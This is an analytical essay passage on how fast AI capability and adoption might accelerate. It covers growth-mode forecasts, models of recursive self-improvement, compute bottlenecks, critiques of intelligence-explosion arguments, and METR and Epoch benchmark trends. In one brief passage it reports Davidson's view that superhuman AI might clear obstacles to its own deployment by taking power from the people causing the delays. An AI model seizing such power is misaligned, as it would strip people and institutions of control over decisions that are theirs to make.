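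Hanson also offers a reason why gradual progress in machines could have an abrupt effect on the economy. He pictures the tasks people do as a landscape, with the most human ones on the highest ground, and machine ability as a rising sea. For centuries the water has risen slowly up a slope, and people have moved to other work. If many jobs lie on a plateau at about the same height, one more small rise would flood nearly all of them. This could happen without an intelligence explosion, as long as machines can do most mental work about as well as people and factories can make them faster than parents can raise children.

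As a forecast, though, this rests on only two earlier switches, and the records for the first are poor. Hanson's numbers also depend heavily on how he fits the curves. The last two switches sped growth up by 60 to 250 times, and he infers that the next economy would double every week to every month. Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His shorter range makes more sense with the model he preferred in the earlier paper, which allowed old and new modes to overlap and put industry's true doubling time at about six years. In that model the world was still partway through a slow change to industry, and growth should have picked up as industry took over around 2020, but world growth has stayed near 3%.

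The growth modes are more useful as an argument against assuming the present rate is permanent. An economist in the farming era could have had thousands of years of data showing that output doubled every 900 years and still have been badly wrong about the next few centuries.

### Other smooth curves

Kurzweil expects one continuous acceleration, unlike Hanson, who sees long steady periods with rare switches. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off. The overall curve stays smooth because a new technology takes over before the old one is exhausted, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. He also expects people to merge with machines gradually, by adding computing power to their own minds a little at a time. The transition is still a singularity in his account because so much has changed by the end.

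In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects progress to keep accelerating and thinks the change will be gradual mainly in how people experience it. He imagines AI doing a decade of research in a year or even a month, and robots building more robots and chip factories. He thinks entire categories of jobs will disappear, but he also expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, and that society will adopt a new social contract through small changes that add up over decades.

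His main evidence is that people adapt quickly, and his example is how jobs changed after the industrial revolution. By Hanson's reckoning, that transition took a few centuries, so it is a strange example of speed. People did eventually find new work, though many of them were the grandchildren of those who had lost the old work. The example supports the idea that humans can adapt to almost anything given enough time, but it doesn't show whether they could adapt to a decade of research every month.

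Genewein and colleagues suggest that if AI progress keeps accelerating, society might go through a series of transformations, as AI produces breakthroughs in one field after another, instead of a single change when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. They define AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, in their sense, would beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Society could change a great deal between the two. They present the series of transformations as a possibility rather than a forecast, and they also leave open that AI will level off near the human level, or that self-improvement will produce hyperbolic growth for a time.

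Their report also describes a gradual change that would happen even if the best AI stopped improving. They estimate that the computing cost of a given piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. An ability that only a large laboratory can afford now would become affordable to governments, then companies, then schools and households. Each group might experience the change as sudden, but it would take a decade to spread through society.

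### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect the change to take much longer than any of these writers do. Their examples of normal technology include electricity and the internet, so the term is not meant to belittle AI. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they expect it to transform the economy about as fast as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

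They separate four processes that people often run together:

- Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and raises what AI can do in principle.
- Application turns the methods into products that somebody can use for a particular purpose.
- Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion is the spread of adoption through society, which may require new kinds of organisation, new habits and new laws.

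Each process has its own speed limit. A laboratory can release a better model every few months, but turning it into a product for hospitals takes longer because the product must work reliably for real patients, not just on a test. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that lawyers don't spend all day answering bar exam questions, so a top score on the exam is weak evidence of how much legal work an AI can take over. They have since applied the same distinctions to coding agents.

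Progress is also slower where mistakes are dangerous. A self-driving car company has to show that its cars are safe on real roads before it can expand its service, and a serious crash can set it back years. Developers learn a great deal from this experience, but a more intelligent model wouldn't help them get it much faster.

Diffusion is the slowest part, and Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is the electric motor. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Many owners had just replaced their steam engine with a large electric motor. The gains came once they rebuilt their factories to place machines in the order of the work, which also required new kinds of management, hiring and training. Companies had to discover this by trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need the same kind of reorganisation, so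 they expect its diffusion to take decades.

The electrification argument is stronger for output and felt change than for capability. Nothing that happened in those factories slowed the development of better motors. Similarly, AI could go from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them within three years, as Davidson estimates, while most offices were still working out how to use the models from the start of that period. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that there will be runaway growth in capability, partly because they think knowledge about the world has to come from the world, but the forty years of electrification aren't evidence for that doubt.

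### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

The main reason to think AI will spread faster than history suggests is that it might help with its own adoption. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself, but an AI that can do office work might be able to write the software that connects it to a hospital's records, train the staff and prepare the documents for the regulator.

Davidson expects delays to shorten as AI improves. People have to rearrange their work around a weak system's gaps before it becomes useful, but a system that can do a whole job requires much less rearranging. Competition would also push companies and armies to deploy AI before they felt ready. Superhuman AI might remove the remaining delays by running the deployment itself or, in the worst case, by taking power from the people causing them.

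How much this helps depends on what causes the delay. AI could plausibly shorten a delay that consists of programming, paperwork or training from years to weeks. But if doctors need to know whether patients are still healthy five years after a treatment, the trial takes five years, however capable the system that designed it. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that organisations learn much of what they need to know by using a technology and seeing what goes wrong. People may also refuse to go faster. A court can decide to keep human judges, and an AI isn't entitled to overrule that decision even if it is more persuasive or more accurate.

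The obstacles are weakest in AI research and chip production, the areas that matter most to Davidson's feedback loop. Neither deals directly with the public, so he expects less regulation and distrust there. An AI company can use its newest model on its own code the day training ends. A slow rollout in hospitals and schools would therefore do little to slow AI's improvement, except by reducing the revenue that pays for it.

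If adoption stays slow while capability keeps rising, unused abilities will accumulate. Davidson thinks most of AI's effect on the world might then come quite suddenly, once AI can clear the obstacles to its own adoption. He also considers it plausible that AI capable of killing everyone will exist before AI has added $10 trillion a year to the world economy. In that case, the years of visible upheaval that Christiano expects as a warning would come too late or not at all.

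## What decides whether self-improvement explodes, continues steadily or fades?

An intelligence explosion requires AI to get better at research faster than new improvements get harder to find. A short equation shows what happens in either case.

Let $A$ be the level of AI software, meaning how much intellectual work a fixed stock of chips can do, and suppose that

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

The left side is the speed of improvement. The constant $k$ sets the general pace, and the exponent $p$ sets how much the speed rises as the software gets better. When $A$ doubles, the speed goes up by a factor of $2^p$. But the next doubling requires twice as large an increase in $A$, so it takes $2/2^p$, or $2^{1-p}$, times as long as the one before.

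The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| Exponent $p$ | First four doublings (years) | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 | 75 years |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | 3.3 years |

With an exponent of 0.5 progress fades, though it never stops, and software still improves about 26-fold in the first ten years. An exponent of exactly 1 gives ordinary exponential growth. With an exponent of 1.5 the doublings shrink so quickly that all of them together take a finite time:

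$$1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + 0.35 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 2^{-0.5}} \approx 3.4 \text{ years}$$

At that point the formula reaches infinity.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) studies this equation and treats the infinity as a sign that some change of regime is coming. In the basic version, AI takes over from human engineers while it is doubling every 18 months, the exponent is 2, and $A$ reaches infinity 2.2 years later. The same formula gives 4.3 years with an exponent of 1.5 and about 22 years with 1.1. So growth can be explosive in the mathematical sense and still take a couple of decades. Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity if its percentage rate rises only with the logarithm of $A$.

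### Returns to research

Nobody can measure $p$ for fully automated research directly, because people still do part of the work. Researchers instead use the history of human research to estimate the returns to research, $r$, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles.

Eth and Davidson explain why $r$ matters with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The model starts with one AI, which writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fades. Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three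 papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before. The second doubling then takes 1.5 months, each later one is shorter still, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. But the workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up as long as the work needed for each doubling grows less than twofold, which means $r$ is greater than 1.

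Forethought doesn't write its model in terms of $p$, but the conversion is short. If $E$ is cumulative research effort, then $A$ grows in proportion to $E^r$. Once AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort accumulates in proportion to $A$. Together these give

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto E^{r-1} \times A \propto A^{\,2 - 1/r}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 2 - \frac{1}{r}$$

The three exponents in the table above correspond to an $r$ of two thirds, 1 and 2.

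To estimate $r$, researchers roughly divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, the typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year, which suggests an $r$ of 4. Forethought advises taking that figure with a large grain of salt. Epoch AI's estimates for particular fields are more careful:

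| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Solving logical puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 0.61 |

The last column shows what would happen if AI took over the research and $r$ stayed the same. Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these fields, but its range is 0.8 to 2.4, so progress might fade even there.

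Forethought then adjusts the estimate by judgement. The measurements leave out gains from better prompts and tools, which might double $r$, and entirely new abilities, which might double it again. That suggests an $r$ of 1 to 4. But researchers were also getting more and more computing power during this period, which may explain some of the progress. With hardware held constant, Forethought's best guess falls to between 0.5 and 2. At an $r$ of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes 0.71 times as long. The adjustments are bigger than the gap between the measured 1.4 and the threshold of 1, so whether $r$ is above the threshold depends largely on them.

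Even fading progress could be fast. In a scenario from Forethought, the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If $r$ is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so over all five, software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. If $r$ is 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

While people still do part of the research, a better AI raises research output by less than these models assume. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, handle this by multiplying three numbers:

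- the return to research, which is $r$ again
- how much a more capable AI adds to research effort
- how much capability the resulting algorithms add

If the product is greater than 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the last of the three numbers at 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, the middle number must then be greater than 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

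For comparison, staff at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, when Claude was 16 points lower, any benefit was hard to detect. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded ($4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. If the true gain was twofold, it was about 4% a point.

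The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate they cite is that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. They don't do this calculation, but if research effort still triples, the return to research becomes $\ln 10 / \ln 3$, or about 2.1, and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam sees a much wider gap, calculating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also fitted a model of self-improvement in 2026. They found that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, since ideas also got harder to find in Forethought's explosive case.

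All of these numbers will probably change. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of AI on research effort to keep rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, the evaluation organisation METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though some critics attribute this to spending on chips.

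### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company with a million automated researchers and no more chips than before might have a million people's worth of ideas waiting in a queue. Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function, and a common one is

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

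Here $F$ is effective research effort, $K$ is computing power for experiments, $L$ is intellectual labour by people or AIs, and $\gamma$ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will raise its computing power per worker by $\sigma$%. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $K^\gamma L^{1-\gamma}$.

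Suppose computing power stays fixed, both inputs have equal weight, and labour multiplies:

| $\sigma$ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

If $\sigma$ is below 1, the scarcer input sets a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this does to self-improvement. In their model, software improves at a speed proportional to $A^\phi F^\lambda$, where $\phi$ represents how existing progress affects further progress and $\lambda$ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Once AI labour is abundant, the exponent in the growth equation becomes

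$$p = \begin{cases} \phi + \lambda & \text{if } \sigma > 1 \\ \phi + (1-\gamma)\lambda & \text{if } \sigma = 1 \\ \phi & \text{if } \sigma < 1 \end{cases}$$

If $\phi = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, then $r$ is 2, the top of Forethought's range. With equal weights, $p is 1.5, 1 or 0.5, depending on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. So $\sigma$ alone can turn an explosion into steady growth or a fade, even when the returns to research are high. When $\sigma$ is below 1, an explosion requires a $\phi$ above 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a $\phi$ implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then set off an explosion without AI.

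To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff numbers and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per person. The size of that response gave an estimate of 2.58, which would mean that extra researchers can easily make up for scarce chips.

However, researchers may need to run experiments almost as large as the best current models. Those models have grown so fast that each experiment has become more expensive, even though computing has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, they estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. Negative values aren't possible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without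 more experiments.

Both estimates are uncertain because they rest on only 27 data points, one for each company in each year, and on a guess about how much computing power went into research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate of −0.10 badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that in 2024, OpenAI put about 90% of its research and development computing into experiments and 10% into final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

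Because there is so little data, the arguments about how researchers use experiments matter more. Forethought points out that better software reduces the compute an experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher could run experiments at that scale. But better software also improves the best model a company can train, so with a fixed supply of chips, the number of experiments at the frontier stays the same.

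Forethought's other reply, that small experiments can stand in for large ones, is harder to dismiss. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If small experiments are that informative, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power of one full-sized experiment. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off gain like this speeds up research but doesn't change whether self-improvement explodes. To change that, AIs would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Even then, some algorithms may help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which, once software has advanced too far ahead of the available chips, better algorithms no longer raise capability at all.

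People can also be a bottleneck. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a result by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Automating invention makes growth accelerate without limit only if the automation is complete. If people still have to do some important part, that part limits how fast growth can be. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes cheaper AI, which can do more of the tasks it already does, from more capable AI, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks in the model are poor substitutes for one another, making AI cheaper isn't enough to remove the limit. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea of weak links to economy-wide growth.

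Copies of an AI may also contribute less than the same number of independent researchers. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more agents in parallel mostly saves time, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, may be a counterexample, since many people credit the solution to a large swarm of agents.

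### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt that it would then improve itself explosively. One is that the hypothesis requires extraordinary evidence, because very fast growth would have to continue until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. The estimates above don't meet that standard. But the best guess for $r$ runs from 0.5 to 2, a range that includes the threshold, so it's also hard to treat an explosion as wildly improbable from the start.

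His most familiar objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies developed more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. In the semiconductor industry, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research.

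But Moore's law is a strange example to use against an explosion, because research on chips had returns far above the threshold even as it got much harder. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period. Research effort increased eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings, so $r$ was about 5. Thorstad doesn't make this calculation, but Forethought reports similar figures for hardware, about 7 over the long run and 5 for recent graphics chips, and warns that they may be too high. These returns didn't lead to an explosion because chips weren't doing the research.

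Some of the historical decline in research productivity may also have come from a fall in researchers' average ability. Ekerdt's *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* estimates that this average fell by 37% to 53% as the American research sector expanded. Correcting for this shrinks the measured decline in productivity by the same proportion. A company could add copies of its best AI without a similar drop in average ability.

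Thorstad has a stronger objection, that a single bottleneck could slow everything else. Computing power is an obvious candidate. If Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is right, that bottleneck alone would probably prevent a software-only explosion.

He also appeals to physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten atoms across, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These facts limit hardware, but the explosion Forethought describes would run on existing chips. Software must have a limit too, and Forethought agrees that $r$ will eventually fall to zero. It expects that limit to be far above the human level, partly because humans are probably just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science.

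The last of the five objections is that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which few people would say. This objection depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are already logarithmic. Against a given opponent, every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so linear growth in the rating is exponential growth in that ratio. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem. Their condition depends on how much extra research a better AI does, so it comes out the same whichever scale they use for capability.

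Thorstad's best argument is in his reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers suggested that greater intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who he thought was only somewhat more able than an average person but who helped design the computer. Thorstad answers that one example from the beginning of a field, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show what will happen after many rounds of improvement. The estimates of $r$ have the same limitation. Data on image recognition between 2012 and 2022 are much better evidence than a single anecdote, but they don't show whether $r$ would stay above 1 through the twentieth doubling.

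### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The 1960 population model that Thorstad uses as a warning was the work of Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who fitted a curve to estimates covering roughly two thousand years. Their curve was close to

$$\text{population} \approx \frac{179 \text{ billion}}{\text{years left until 13 November 2026}}$$

For 1960 the formula gives 2.7 billion people, not far from the actual 3 billion. The formula is the growth equation with $p$ close to 2, so each doubling took about half as long as the one before. On the chosen date, the formula reaches infinity.

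Three weeks after that Friday, the world has about 8.3 billion people. According to the formula, the population should have passed that number in 2005 and reached 179 billion by November 2025. Kendiukhov notes that population left the hyperbolic trend around 1970, only ten years after the forecast.

The usual explanation for the trend is a feedback loop. More people produce more inventions, better farming and medicine keep more people alive, and the larger population invents still more. After 1970, harvests still grew, medicine improved and invention continued. But as people became richer and better educated, more of their children survived and contraception spread, they chose to have smaller families. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and now have a little over two. The loop broke because extra resources no longer led to extra people, well before the planet ran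 out of food or space.

A good fit over many centuries was therefore poor evidence about the next seventy years, because it couldn't show whether the cause of the growth would continue. Examining each link in the loop is a more useful way to forecast self-improvement than extending the curve. In AI, better software leads to more research, which leads to better software. A shortage of chips or good ideas could break that loop, and so could a decision by companies or governments to use AI for something else. But while parents had their own reasons for wanting fewer children, competing AI companies have a strong reason to keep putting their gains back into research.

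The world's population has still grown by more than five billion since 1960, so the failed forecast doesn't mean that an AI explosion would stop at a harmless level either.

### How long would an explosion last?

In the example with $p = 1.5$, software has improved a thousandfold after 3.3 years. The formula reaches a millionfold improvement 38 days later and infinity about a day after that. Those last weeks are the closest any of these models comes to a step, but they are also where the formula is least believable.

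One reason is that training a new model takes time. If this means that no doubling can take less than a month, the limit has no effect for the first 3.2 years, while software improves 256-fold. After that, growth is only exponential, and reaching a millionfold improvement takes another year instead of eleven weeks. Forethought expects companies to shorten their training runs as algorithms improve, using part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner and the rest to build a better model. That would lower the minimum doubling time, but each run would still take some time.

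AI might also speed up only some parts of research, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause growth spurts. For example, if training depends on two processes that cost the same and AI improves only one of them, total efficiency can at most double, however much that one improves. An explosion could then consist of several short bursts, each ending when the part AI hasn't improved becomes the bottleneck.

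How far software can improve also matters. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes the distance to the limits of software in its model, along with the initial speedup, $r$ and the diminishing returns to parallel work. In the example with $p = 1.5$, if returns fell below the threshold after four doublings, the explosive phase would last about two and a half years and leave software 16 times better. With room for twenty doublings, it would last less than a year longer and leave software a million times better. The change is physically a steep interval in both cases, but in the second nearly all of the improvement comes in the last few days.

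## Have AI capabilities so far risen in jumps or along a curve?

So far AI capabilities have mostly risen along a curve, which became steeper around the end of 2024. Some growth models predict that each doubling will take less time than the last and others predict that it will take more, and there are now enough test results to look for either pattern.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The most systematic attempt is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which appeared in April. It covers four measures of capability:

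- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, on a logarithmic scale
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest is a straight line, which means a constant rate of progress. Others bend upwards by different amounts, and the most extreme is a hyperbola. Another uses two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models.

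A flexible enough curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For its own index, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions were from the scores over the next six months. Then it added one more model and repeated the test. This partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that gradualists choose their trend line afterwards, because each curve had to predict scores it hadn't been fitted to. But Epoch AI chose the eight curves in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had arrived.

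The two separate lines predicted three of the four measures better than the single straight line did. Reasoning models started above the old trend and then improved two to three times as fast, so the data contain a modest jump as well as a steeper slope. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well, so nobody can yet say whether progress has settled at a faster steady pace or is still speeding up. Epoch AI also warns that reasoning wasn't the only thing that changed. In the same few months, companies began using more computing power on each answer and relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

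WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. This may be because companies didn't train their models for such restricted conditions, or because one year of scores from before reasoning models is too little to reveal a change. The three measures that accelerated depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

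### METR's time horizons

To measure a time horizon, METR pays skilled people to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. It runs an AI model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds the length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length is the time a person needs, and that the model is usually several times faster. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length rather than the model's chance on each one. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks around that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

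METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the frontier had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR has revised that rate several times:

| Estimate | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
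| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

Part of the change is real, since the horizon has grown faster since 2024 than before on any version of the test, but part comes from the choice of tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. The AI models hadn't changed, but the new set lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the slope steeper. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old tasks, or tenfold growth a year, and 89 days on the new ones, or seventeenfold.

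In early 2026 the essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the fast pace would fade in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep multiplying the computing power they put into reinforcement learning. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks.

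The horizons are much less certain than this suggests. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66, and warns that the recent acceleration may be partly an artefact. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, which mattered most in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could have trained for them without meaning to.

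Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. He says the tasks are unrealistic because a computer must be able to score them, they involve no cooperation with anyone else, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also thinks METR timed too few people and that the group wasn't representative.

Such errors affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend, and the check couldn't rule this out.

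A trend can also be reliable on METR's tasks but not hold for ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from inside two AI companies to calculate that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were more than thirty times longer. Naam also found that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. Some of the difference in task length arises because METR times people who are new to each task, and a company's own experts would finish sooner. That wouldn't explain the slower growth, which is the more serious objection, though the evidence for it covers only a few months at one company.

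### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest candidate for a jump in the past two years is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch index, which includes internal tests, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. On Anthropic's chart, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos about 161. At the earlier pace of 15.7 points a year, that eight-point gain would have taken six months instead of two.

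How large an acceleration this implies depends on where the new trend is supposed to begin. Anthropic tried two starting points:

| Trend line broken at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 times |

With the later break, the new slope depends almost entirely on Mythos, so the line has to rise steeply to reach it. We can't tell from a single surprising model whether capabilities jumped once or started rising faster.

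The next model made the jump look like a one-off. Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos, and now put the trend through Opus 4.6 at 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that trend, or less than a month ahead of it, while Mythos was 5.8 points above, or about five months ahead.

The probable reason is size. According to leaked information, Mythos belonged to a new class of models larger than the Opus series. A company that trains an unusually large model gets a gain that its smaller models don't share, unless it then uses the large model to train or design them. Nine days was almost no time to do that, although Anthropic's staff probably had access to Mythos for a while before the announcement. Anthropic credited the gain to advances by its human researchers but wouldn't give details.

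By November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had changed the picture again by drawing on models that Anthropic had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still see one step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. With the unreleased models included, progress stays fast after Mythos. This agrees with Anthropic's lower estimate from April and suggests that the fourfold estimate was an artifact of where the trend line was split.

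Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also cautions that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. How much of the acceleration AI itself caused is a separate question. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. There is less sign of acceleration outside Anthropic. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's in-house version of the index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024.

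### Crashing waves or a rising tide?

An overall score can rise smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes two ways AI might overtake workers. In a "crashing wave", AI goes within a few years from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding, and the people who do that work may get little warning. In a "rising tide", success improves more gradually across many kinds of task at once.

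METR's data suggest waves, and a short calculation shows how long one would last. METR models the chance of success on a task of length $t$ with a curve of the form

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

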